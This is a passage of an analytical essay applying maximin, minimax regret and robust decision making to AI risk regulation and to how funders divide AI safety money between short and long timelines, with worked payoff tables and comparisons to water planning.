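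AI may meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin that concern probabilities and unacceptable results, but it is much harder to claim that people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary benefits in health, safety and wealth. This strengthens the objection that maximin is trivial. If people could remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they would hardly need a theory to justify paying it. The rule becomes controversial only when precaution means giving up a lot, and Rawls's conditions then no longer support it.

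Economists also object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser has probabilities and ignores them, whereas maximin is meant for people who have none. Others, following Savage, deny that anyone is ever in that position, because every choice implies a probability. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, and that this is no reason to trust those probabilities.

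Sunstein finds it harder to dismiss the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often give at least a range, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a range may be enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall. Sunstein still thinks that cases of complete uncertainty occur and that people face some now.

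This objection is a problem for Tokson, who also defends experts' estimates of the danger. In a survey Tokson cites, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. Tokson argues that experts can support such figures by multiplying their estimates of the chances that very capable AI is developed, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that extinction results. If regulators can rely on these estimates even roughly, they don't need maximin, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify strict rules under expected value too.

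Maximin is also a poor fit for the kind of regulation Tokson supports, because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If safety requirements halved the chance of extinction, maximin would still rank having them and not having them equally, because extinction would be the worst outcome either way. It would favour only a measure that removed the possibility, such as a worldwide ban that nobody could evade. The case for partial protection depends on probabilities, or at least on the judgement that the requirements make disaster less likely.

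Sunstein proposes that regulators consider how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and what they would lose by avoiding it. In one example, a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin favours a ban. But the ban could cost society $2 billion in missed benefits, while allowing the technology could cost only $10 million. This comparison is close to minimax regret. It supports strong precautions against AI if they would prevent an extinction that would otherwise occur, because any missed benefits are unlikely to be as large as that loss.

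Sunstein ends by accepting strong protective measures where a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting would be imprudent, even if society then takes too many precautions. He also warns that a government that spent money to prevent every uncertain catastrophe could have none left for very serious hazards with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Maximin doesn't help set priorities among several possible catastrophes. If AI and an engineered pandemic could each cause extinction, removing only one of these dangers leaves the worst outcome unchanged.

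## Dividing AI funding between conflicting forecasts

A funder can divide its money among several strategies, whereas a government usually has to either adopt a rule or reject it. Whether the funder should divide its money depends heavily on how it makes decisions.

If the AI funder divides its budget only between Sprint and Build, and each produces benefits in proportion to its funding, minimax regret gives Sprint 8/17 of the budget, or about 47 per cent. The largest regret is then about 42 points, compared with at least 80 if the funder had to choose one strategy.

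A funder maximising expected value would put the whole budget into either Build or Sprint. Every pound moved from Build to Sprint changes the expected value by the same amount, so if moving one pound is worthwhile, moving all of them is. With Medium and Long equally likely, Sprint overtakes Build when the chance of Short is about 43 per cent, so the whole budget goes to Build at 42 per cent and to Sprint at 44 per cent. The forum post *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* objects to this kind of jump, in which a slight change in a donor's beliefs redirects all future giving.

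If the probabilities are about right, the jump matters less than it seems to. At 44 per cent, Sprint's expected value is less than two points above Build's, so a funder that chose the wrong one would lose little on average. The loss could be much larger if the true chance is far from 43 per cent.

### Why minimax regret divides the money

People often justify dividing a budget by diminishing returns, where each extra pound does less good than the one before. Minimax regret divides the budget even without them, because the scenario with the largest regret changes as the money moves. While Sprint has less than 47 per cent of the budget, regret is largest in Short, and moving money from Build to Sprint reduces it. Above 47 per cent, regret is largest in Long, and moving more money to Sprint increases it.

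The funder is then acting as if Short had a probability of 9/17 (53 per cent), Long had 8/17 (47 per cent) and Medium had zero. With those probabilities, every division of the budget has the same expected value, so someone who maximises expected value could accept this one. But none of the funder's three advisers holds those probabilities.

A funder maximising expected value also divides the budget when returns diminish. The last column of the table shows how much this funder would give to Sprint if benefits grew with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the budget bought half the benefit of the whole budget. The other columns assume that benefits are proportional to spending.

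| Weights | Expected value of all Sprint | Expected value of all Build | Expected value with 47% for Sprint | Sprint's share with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 43.3 | 56.7 | 50.4 | 37% |
| First adviser | 62 | 38 | 49.3 | 73% |
| Second adviser | 46 | 49 | 47.6 | 47% |
| Third adviser | 24 | 79 | 53.1 | 8% |

Diminishing returns hardly change Sprint's share under minimax regret, raising it to about 48 per cent. The two approaches therefore differ most in how they respond to forecasts. The forecasts of the funder's advisers could put Sprint's share anywhere between 8 and 73 per cent under expected value, but they affect it under minimax regret only if they lead the funder to change its list of scenarios.

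### Manski's case for diversified treatment

Charles Manski has developed the argument for dividing people between treatments when nobody knows which treatment is better. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) illustrates it with an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that one of two treatments works, but not which one, and that taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half of the community, half are certain to survive.

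Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice. If the treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same either way. If one has a 60 per cent chance of working, dividing the community lowers expected survival from 60 to 50 per cent, and the agency has to decide whether avoiding the risk of total loss justifies this reduction.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* gives a general formula for the minimax regret division. If L and U are the lowest and highest results a treatment could have, the share of people who should receive treatment B is:

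(U of B − L of A) ÷ [(U of B − L of A) + (U of A − L of B)]

With Build as A and Sprint as B, the formula gives (90 − 10) ÷ [(90 − 10) + (100 − 10)] = 8/17, the same as before. It works for the funder because each option has its best result in the scenario where the other has its worst.

In Manski's setting, maximin gives everyone the same treatment, because both treatments could have their worst outcomes in the same scenario. The funder's original table has no such scenario, so maximin would also divide the budget, with 45 per cent for Sprint. Suppose the funder adds the scenario in which AI does great harm almost regardless of what anyone does, and Sprint earns 3 points there while Build earns 1. Maximin then puts all the money into Sprint, but the minimax regret division stays the same.

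Dividing people between treatments also produces evidence. If x-pox comes in two waves, the agency can treat half of the first wave with each drug, see which half survives, and save everyone in the second wave. Manski's other example is a school district that offers a new summer course. Pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average without the course, and with it the average could be anything from 0 to 4. Under the rule, the district first assigns 32.5 per cent of pupils to the course, then raises that share to 40, 50, 70 and 100 per cent as results arrive over four years.

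An AI funder could revise its division in the same way. If it ruled out Long, Sprint's share would rise to 73 per cent, and if it ruled out Short, all the remaining money would go to Build. But the funder would mostly learn from its grants how well each kind of work is going. It would learn when AI will arrive by waiting and watching, however it divided the money, so this argument for diversifying is weaker for AI funding than for a drug.

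Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, notes two exceptions to dividing under this rule: large fixed costs, and moral objections such as a belief that similar people should get the same treatment. The moral objection has little force when a funder is choosing between projects. Fixed costs could matter, but in this example they would have to be large. If running two programmes instead of one reduced the funder's payoff by the same number of points in every scenario, dividing would still be better until that reduction reached about 38 points.

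Manski also warns that the method may fail when one treatment affects the results of another. Sprint and Build could compete for the same few researchers, and then the benefits of each would not be proportional to its funding.

### Should donors hedge on other people's behalf?

Philosophers disagree about whether donors should divide their money. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that in simple cases donors do the most expected good by supporting a single charity. He thinks people may avoid risk with their own welfare but should not when they choose for others. He accepts that more realistic cases may offer other reasons to divide. By contrast, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that aversion to risk, or to unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to give to several organisations.

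Snowden's point seriously challenges the minimax regret division. Under the third adviser's forecast, the division gives up 26 of Build's 79 expected points. A saver who hedges gives up some of her own expected wealth for her own security, but a funder that hedges gives up expected benefits to other people. The funder needs to explain why those people would want that. Deep disagreement partly answers this, because the 79 points are only as reliable as the third adviser's forecast.

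Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, had a similar debate. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a 2020 essay on the movement's forum, urged longtermists to learn from DMDU. It accepted that maximising true expected value might be the right aim, but argued that calculating expected value is often a poor way to achieve it when uncertainty is high. Such calculations can look more precise than they are and lead people to neglect broad measures and dangers nobody has thought of.

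The essay also drew on risk management in business. According to the essay, many firms largely stopped estimating how likely each risk was after the 2008 financial crisis and instead assessed how vulnerable they were to it. They compared the worst case with and without protection, which showed managers how much damage they were still accepting.

Several commenters defended using probabilities. One pointed to Philip Tetlock's research, in which skilled forecasters did better than intelligence analysts. Another suspected that organisations avoid forecasts so that nobody can blame them for being wrong, but later became less sure. Others doubted that the essay had described longtermist funders correctly, noting that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had argued against relying on explicit expected value calculations.

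The essay's author, when asked for evidence that the US military's methods worked, admitted having "zero empirical historical evidence" and called the overall case pretty weak. The theoretical argument was better, and a later commenter suggested a way to develop it. A funder can build only a simplified model of the future, and the option with the highest expected value in that model may rank first because of the model's mistakes. A more cautious rule might lose less on average across all the simplified models the funder could have built. This would justify RDM to someone who believes in expected value, but someone would still have to show that RDM's choices do lose less on average.

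Critics of minimax regret also object that it is extremely averse to ambiguity. Suppose the chance of Short is only 1 per cent, and Medium and Long are equally likely. Build then has an expected value of 79.3 points, but a funder using minimax regret still gives 47 per cent of the budget to Sprint and expects 51.7. The funder gives up about a third of the expected benefit to guard against a very unlikely scenario. Dropping Short from the list would avoid this, but any probability cut-off for dropping scenarios would be somewhat arbitrary.

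This objection is decisive if the 1 per cent figure is well founded, but much weaker if one adviser says 1 per cent and another says 60.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a different case for diversification in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that because experts disagree so much, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than hold short or long timelines. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

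Even people known for short timelines often give wide ranges of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Planning only for 2028 would ignore most of the probability in his forecast.

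Ord concludes that governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against AI arriving soon, when they are least prepared. People who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival, but Ord suspects that they undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

A book, for example, takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so this reduction may not change which one they should choose. Ord accepts that there are other reasons to favour urgent work, including how few people do it now.

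Some readers reply that early work has extra advantages. It is easier to design for a world much like today's, the danger may be greater if AI arrives soon, and urgent work often remains useful if AI arrives late. In the funder's table, the last advantage would raise Sprint's payoff in Long. If that payoff were 40 points instead of 10, Sprint's share under minimax regret would rise from 47 to 57 per cent.

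Ord's argument relies on probabilities, so it supports hedging but not minimax regret. A broad forecast alone doesn't give a single funder a reason to divide its budget. If Short means arrival within five years, Ord's probability of one in five is well below the 43 per cent at which Sprint becomes better than Build, and a funder with proportional returns would put everything into Build. The reasons for a mixture are diminishing returns, the different skills of the people doing the work, and Ord's advice to give short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability. He addresses this advice mainly to funders, career advisers and others who shape the work of the whole community.

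### What AI funders use instead

No major AI funder appears to have published an allocation based on minimax regret or RDM. The largest, Coefficient Giving, uses similar-sounding language in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports a diversified approach to AI, supporting work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". But the letter does not describe a set of futures, a standard of success or a regret calculation. Instead, it describes equalising marginal returns, so that the last dollar given to each fund does about as much good as the last dollar given to any other.

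Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains how the organisation divides large sums between causes. The paper argues that philanthropists can take more risk than investors because they face no equivalent of bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving still divides its money, partly because each cause has a limited number of excellent opportunities, and partly because it sees no neutral way to compare the moral views behind the causes. It has no precise formula for this. Its method applies mainly to choices such as the one between animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, and doesn't cover how to divide AI grants between preparing for early and late AI arrival.

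Coefficient Giving handles conflicting timeline forecasts by dividing its AI staff. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams work on particular themes and hedge across timelines. The organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. The head of this work cites shorter timelines as one reason for the increase, but thinks most of it would be worth doing even if AI arrives late.

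Real grants are also hard to sort into Sprint and Build. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new organisation that will do alignment research, so it both pays for urgent work and builds an institution. A funder using the 8/17 rule would first have to decide how to count such a grant.

Other funders also rely on judgements of marginal value. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million to AI work in 2025, out of $34.33 million in total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Its advisers estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do for each applicant, and the fund uses these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating its decisions. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* calls this a simulation process. It differs from RDM because it varies who makes the decisions rather than which future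 occurs.

EA Funds, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with about $1 million, practises hits-based giving. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. This can be compatible with minimising regret, though it sounds like the opposite. A fund could use minimax regret to divide its money between Sprint and Build and still accept many failed grants within each.

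### When other funders have already chosen

Under proportional returns, a funder of that size does not need to take account of what others spend, even though it supplies a tiny part of the field's money. Within each scenario, other funders' grants add the same number of points to all of its options, so they cancel out when it calculates regret, and Sprint's share stays at 47 per cent.

When returns diminish, the best way to divide funding also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose they have already paid for the best urgent projects, so Sprint's payoffs halve to 45, 15 and 5 points. Sprint's share under minimax regret then falls from 47 to 27 per cent. If the funder maximises expected value instead, and Medium and Long are equally likely, it should choose Sprint only if the chance of Short is above 67 per cent, up from 43 per cent before the payoffs fell.

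Other funders' choices also matter if the funder wants to limit the regret of the field as a whole, as Ord's focus on the community's portfolio would suggest. The aim is then for 47 per cent of everyone's money to go to Sprint. A funder with a tenth of the money should split its own budget only if the others give Sprint between about 41 and 52 per cent of theirs. If they give less, it should put everything into Sprint, and if they give more, everything into Build. This fits Coefficient Giving's advice that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

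Small funders could overshoot if they all did this separately. Ten of them might notice that Sprint has too much money and all switch to Build in the same month. They also have to predict how the largest funder will respond, since it may reduce its grants to a project once someone else supports it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026, and more from dozens of other funders. One organisation's judgement therefore affects much of the field.

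EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to planned philanthropy. If that money arrives, later donors could pay for new institutions in the Long scenario, which would reduce the value of funding Build now. If Build's payoff in Long fell from 100 to 50 points, for example, Sprint's share under minimax regret would rise to 67 per cent. But EA Funds and Coefficient Giving both see a reason to build organisations now, because they expect a shortage of organisations able to use the money, and new ones take years to grow.

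The case for minimax regret is therefore strongest for a very large funder whose board cannot agree on a forecast, because how it divides its money largely determines how the field's money is divided. Such a funder would probably split its money anyway because of diminishing returns, but minimax regret would give it a split that doesn't depend on whose forecast prevails. A small funder has more to gain from finding out what other funders have neglected. That is currently difficult. Coefficient Giving's announcement gives totals for its AI work but not the portion that depends on AI arriving soon. Ord suspects that the field is betting on early arrival, but says he cannot be sure without seeing the full portfolio.

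## Where AI differs from rivers and coasts

Robust decision making and minimax regret helped water planners, who also faced deep uncertainty, and this is one argument for using them in AI planning. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* notes that a rule of thumb that works well in one environment may work badly in another, so experience with rivers is evidence about AI only to the extent that the two problems are alike. AI planners have much less of each advantage that water planners have: models they can check against measurements, a system that doesn't react to plans, decades in which to change course, control over their own infrastructure, such as dams and pumps, and broad agreement about what failure looks like.

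### Models that are hard to check

In the summer of 2024, the US Bureau of Reclamation's "most probable" forecast was that Lake Powell would hold 10.36 million acre-feet of water at the end of July 2025. *Awaiting the Colorado River 24-Month Study* (Fleck, Castle and colleagues, 2025) reports that it held 7.46 million, 28 per cent less. A Utah State University team found that the bureau's August forecasts tended to overestimate how much water the lake would hold at the end of the year, according to The Journal's *Federal water projections for Lake Powell, other reservoirs are ‘too rosy’*. One likely cause is climate change. Pagosa Daily Post's *Dim View of Colorado River Too Optimistic?* describes a paper arguing that warming has changed rainfall, evaporation and run-off, so models built on the old patterns work less well.

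But researchers could find this bias because anyone can measure a lake, and planners can now allow for it. The Bureau of Reclamation has also submitted studies of its own forecast errors to peer review. The reviewers asked whether second-year forecasts should aim for accuracy or a wider range, and the bureau explained why it put the wider range first.

Models of AI progress have had much less testing. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed, with 33 parameters. The model forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that a single parameter could move that date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a simpler model with eight parameters and wanted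 to test it on data from before 2026, but there is almost nothing to test it on because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

Forecasters can already score some of their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. This is useful evidence, but predicting one quantity well doesn't show that a forecaster will predict another well.

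In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar answers, which made them somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this at less than 4 per cent, they reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and they have not settled why the model was wrong. All three August methods supplied one input to the same model, so their agreement couldn't reveal a fault in the rest of it.

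Such models can still support conditional statements. In Kwa's model, the date depends mainly on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and on how much better AI must get to take over more of the work. A planner can vary both assumptions and see which strategies fail, which is how RDM normally uses models.

Models of a policy's effects are weaker. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies agreements to slow AI down, assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40 per cent if governments cap the risk that each company may take. Both figures are judgements borrowed from the AI Futures Project. The paper also tests 25 per cent at full speed. A planner can use the model to check whether a strategy depends on the higher full-speed figure, but not to find out which of the two is right.

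A model that fits the past well can still fail to predict the future. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a curve that three researchers fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has passed with the population still finite. Some models of self-improving AI also produce infinite progress in a finite time, and researchers interpret this as the point where the model breaks down. A planner also has to be wary of results from just before that point.

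### Rivals who read the plan

AI companies and governments react to forecasts and to one another's plans, whereas a river's flow doesn't change because a city publishes a drought plan. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. They compare this with Moore's law, a forecast of steady progress in computer chips that became a target because firms knew they would fall behind if they missed it.

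Strategic reaction also undermines the payoff table, which assumes that the planner's choice doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Suppose a government could combine Build with an agreement that delays transformative AI but lowers the payoff by 5 points in every scenario. Build with the agreement would score worse than Build alone in every column, so the government would reject it as dominated. But the table omits the agreement's only benefit, which is to move the world from the Short column to the Long one.

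Analysts can repair the table by making each scenario a description of how others would respond.

| Choice | AI arrives early regardless | AI arrives late regardless | AI arrives late only with the agreement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 10 | 100 | 10 | 85 |
| Build with the agreement | 5 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

Minimax regret now favours the agreement. But an opponent could add a scenario in which AI arrives early only if the government signs, perhaps because less careful rivals race ahead. In that scenario, Build alone earns 100 points and Build with the agreement earns 5, so signing has a regret of 95 and the choice switches back. The parties are now arguing about which reactions to list rather than about dates.

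Water planners have some experience of this problem. *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects* (2018) describes how a new reservoir can encourage people to use more water, which cancels the benefit and leaves them more exposed to drought. Gold, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Pathways*, used an optimisation algorithm to find how neighbouring utilities could gain by abandoning a robust regional plan. Their test case was hypothetical, but AI analysts could search a safety agreement for similar incentives to abandon it.

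Demand for water usually grows through the separate choices of many households, while an AI company can study a rule and look for a way to defeat it. One company's choice can also release another from its obligations. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. In *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) treats adaptive opponents as a separate problem and suggests strategies that include learning and changing tactics faster. A government that reviews its plan every few years would struggle to do that.

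### Less time to change course

Reviews every ten years have been frequent enough for London's flood defences. In the main case of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, lasts 18 months. Even the slower case of 36 months would fit between two of the Dutch Delta Programme's reviews, which happen every six years.

Scenarios also go out of date while people are writing them. The think tank CFG worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising them to include new developments. During the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

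Analysis can keep up with this pace. Kwa built and wrote up the eight-parameter model in about 15 hours, and rerunning it with new figures takes far less time. Institutions are slower, which is why *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the capacity to act early and expand their response quickly. The pace is also disputed. One argument collected in *Why They Disagree* (2025) is that physical limits and growing friction will prevent a sudden takeoff and leave society time to respond, which would make AI more comparable to rivers and coasts than it appears.

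Irreversible outcomes are a more serious difference. A reservoir can refill after a drought, but nobody can take back stolen model weights or revise a plan after human extinction. Mengesha argues that the greater severity of AI risks and the shorter time to respond rule out the trial and error through which coordination developed in older safety regimes. Defenders of adaptive planning can rightly answer that irreversibility makes it more valuable to keep options open, but planners then have to put some protections in place before any trigger is reached, and learn from exercises and near misses.

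### Outcomes that depend on many actors

A water agency that decides to install a pump can usually install it. AI outcomes depend on developers, cloud providers, operators of infrastructure and several governments, none of which has authority over all the others. Suppose a safeguard works only if five companies all adopt it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the rest:

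0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The safeguard fails about four times in ten even though every company is likely to cooperate.

Water agencies often depend on partners too, as the seven Colorado River states have shown. *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating* tests what happens when cities depart from a shared water plan they agreed to, and maps how far they can depart before the plan stops being robust. AI planners could do the same. If engineers could redesign the safeguard so that any four of the five companies were enough, it would work 92 per cent of the time.

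A planner can also analyse only the decisions it controls, such as a foundation's grants or a ministry's budget, and treat everyone else's behaviour as uncertain. The analysis should then include only options that the planner can carry out. Adding a worldwide pause to one ministry's options would distort a minimax regret comparison, because it would raise the regret of the options the ministry can choose even though the ministry cannot choose the pause.

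### Disagreement about failure

The Colorado River states disagreed about who should give up water, but a reservoir too low to release water is a failure for all of them. AI policy has fewer outcomes that everyone considers failures. Sarma and colleagues list a loss of competitive position to other nations among the harms of being unprepared, but an official in one of those nations might consider it a success. Among the harms of regulation, they list the research it deterred, which nobody can measure because it never happened.

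A shared line between success and failure would remove much of the difficulty. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), a paper about training AI agents in simulated environments, proves that minimax regret will pick a strategy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a strategy exists. The proof assumes that every result is clearly a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two classes is wider than the differences within them.

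The AI funder can apply this by scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. At a standard of 45 points, only Reserve passes in all three scenarios, so it is the minimax regret choice. At 60 points, every strategy fails in some scenario where another passes, so all four have a maximum regret of 1 and tie. The theorem helps only when the parties agree on a standard and some strategy meets it in every scenario.

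Analysts using RDM can report several measures side by side, so the parties can look for a strategy that satisfies all of them. Some of their disagreements may also be about facts. *Why They Disagree* classifies the dispute over how quickly decisive AI capabilities could emerge as a difference in forecasts, which new evidence could narrow. But if one party regards any delay as a failure and another regards any release without proof of safety as a failure, running more simulations won't produce a strategy that satisfies both.

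### When one scenario has far more at stake

So far the funder's three scenarios have had similar stakes. Suppose instead that success matters ten times as much in Short, because good preparation could prevent a catastrophe there.

| Strategy | Short | Medium | Long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 900 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Build | 100 | 60 | 100 | 800 |
| Split | 400 | 55 | 55 | 500 |
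| Reserve | 450 | 45 | 45 | 450 |

Minimax regret now picks Sprint instead of Split. If the funder divides its budget between Sprint and Build, and the stakes in Short are k times the original ones, Sprint's share is:

80k ÷ (80k + 90)

Sprint's share of the money is 47 per cent when k is 1, about 90 per cent when k is 10 and 99.9 per cent when k is 1,000. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future lives, so k could be enormous. Almost all the money would then go to Sprint, whether the probability of Short was one in two or one in a million, because the formula doesn't include that probability.

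With tenfold stakes, Sprint is a reasonable choice for this funder. If Medium and Long are equally likely, Sprint has a higher expected value than Build once the chance of Short exceeds 7 per cent. All three advisers would now recommend Sprint, including the one who puts Short at 10 per cent. Minimax regret gives a poor recommendation when the chance of Short is far below 7 per cent. At 1 per cent, Build has an expected value of about 80 points and Sprint about 29, but the rule still selects Sprint.

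Adding a second catastrophe can cancel the first one's effect on the funder's choice. If the stakes in Long are also ten times as large, perhaps because institutions founded now could prevent a later disaster, Sprint's share goes back to 47 per cent and Split wins among the original four strategies. The choice therefore depends on which disasters someone has thought to describe. Sarma and colleagues warn that appeals to catastrophic risk can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Under minimax regret, such appeals can do so without any claim about how likely the catastrophe is.

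### Remedies for extreme stakes

The funder could drop any scenario with a probability below, say, 5 per cent. But if its estimate for Short fell from 6 to 4 per cent, Sprint's share would fall from 90 per cent to nothing. A fixed cut-off also ignores the stakes. If the stakes in Short were 1,000 times as high, a funder comparing Sprint and Build by expected value would choose Sprint even if the chance of Short were 0.1 per cent.

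*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes weighting the regret under each forecast, which avoids the sudden jump. Suppose one forecast gives Short a probability of 1 and another gives Long a probability of 1. The funder can cancel the tenfold stakes and bring Sprint's share back to 47 per cent by giving the first forecast a weight of 0.1. If the stakes were a million times as large, the weight would have to be one in a million to do the same. Hardly anyone could defend that weight over one in a thousand, but one in a thousand would give Sprint 99.9 per cent of the budget.

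Another possibility is to cap the payoffs, so that anything above a certain number of points counts as that number.

| Cap (points) | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 800 | 500 | 450 | Sprint |
| 500 | 90 | 400 | 100 | 55 | Reserve |
| 200 | 90 | 100 | 45 | 55 | Split |
| 120 | 90 | 20 | 45 | 55 | Build |

The numbers under the strategies are their largest regrets. Any of the four strategies can win depending on the cap, so people who disagree about the strategy will disagree about the cap. A cap is also hard to justify morally. With a cap of 200 points, the rule treats Sprint, Split and Reserve as equally good in Short, although Sprint achieves at least twice as much as the others. If the points stand for lives saved, the funder would be counting the extra lives as worth nothing.

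The funder could instead treat the catastrophe separately by giving its board two figures for each strategy, the regret in Short and the largest regret in any other scenario. Moving from Split to Reserve lowers the first figure from 500 to 450 and raises the second from 45 to 55. Moving from Reserve to Sprint lowers the first from 450 to 0 and raises the second from 55 to 90. The board could then, for example, set a limit of 60 points of regret outside Short and choose Reserve, which has the least regret in Short within that limit.

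Keeping the measures separate seems the best of these remedies, because the board can see what it is giving up and doesn't need an exact exchange rate between extinction and ordinary benefits. The members still need a rough view of the odds, because a board that always puts avoiding the catastrophe first will choose Sprint however unlikely Short is.

### Futures that nobody listed

The actual future may not be among the listed scenarios. To get some idea of how a robust strategy would fare in that case, the funder can hide one scenario, choose a strategy by minimax regret on the other two, and check how it does in the hidden one. The table shows the results of this test with the original payoffs.

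| Hidden scenario | Choice from the other two | Its regret in the hidden scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Split | 5 |
| Short | Build | 80 |
| Long | Sprint | 90 |

The strategy chosen for two extremes also does well between them, but the other strategies do badly in a future outside the range they were chosen for. Three invented scenarios are a small test, though this pattern is expected when results change gradually from one scenario to the next. A strategy that does well across a wide list of scenarios therefore offers some protection against an unlisted future within that range. It offers much less against a future that differs in a way nobody thought to vary.

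Adding a scenario called "something else" doesn't solve this. Helgeson cites theorists who have worked out how a decision maker might account for knowing that a list of scenarios is incomplete. But to calculate regret, the funder would need to know what each strategy would achieve in the missing scenario.

Engineers often choose protections that don't depend on predicting the event. Gutfraind interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that both groups relied on several layers of defence, robust design and the ability to recover. Their agreement shows that experienced people in very different fields find these strategies useful, but not how well the strategies work. The strategies also have limits, since designers may still rely on some idea of the type or size of the shock.

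In the funder's table, Reserve is the closest to this kind of protection. With equal weights on the listed scenarios, it scores 5 points less than Split on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an unlisted future, Reserve is the better choice only if it would score over 45 points more than Split there. If the chance is 20 per cent, it would need to score over 20 points more. The funder can't calculate Reserve's advantage in a future it hasn't imagined, but it can ask whether emergency planning would still be useful if most of its assumptions about AI were wrong.
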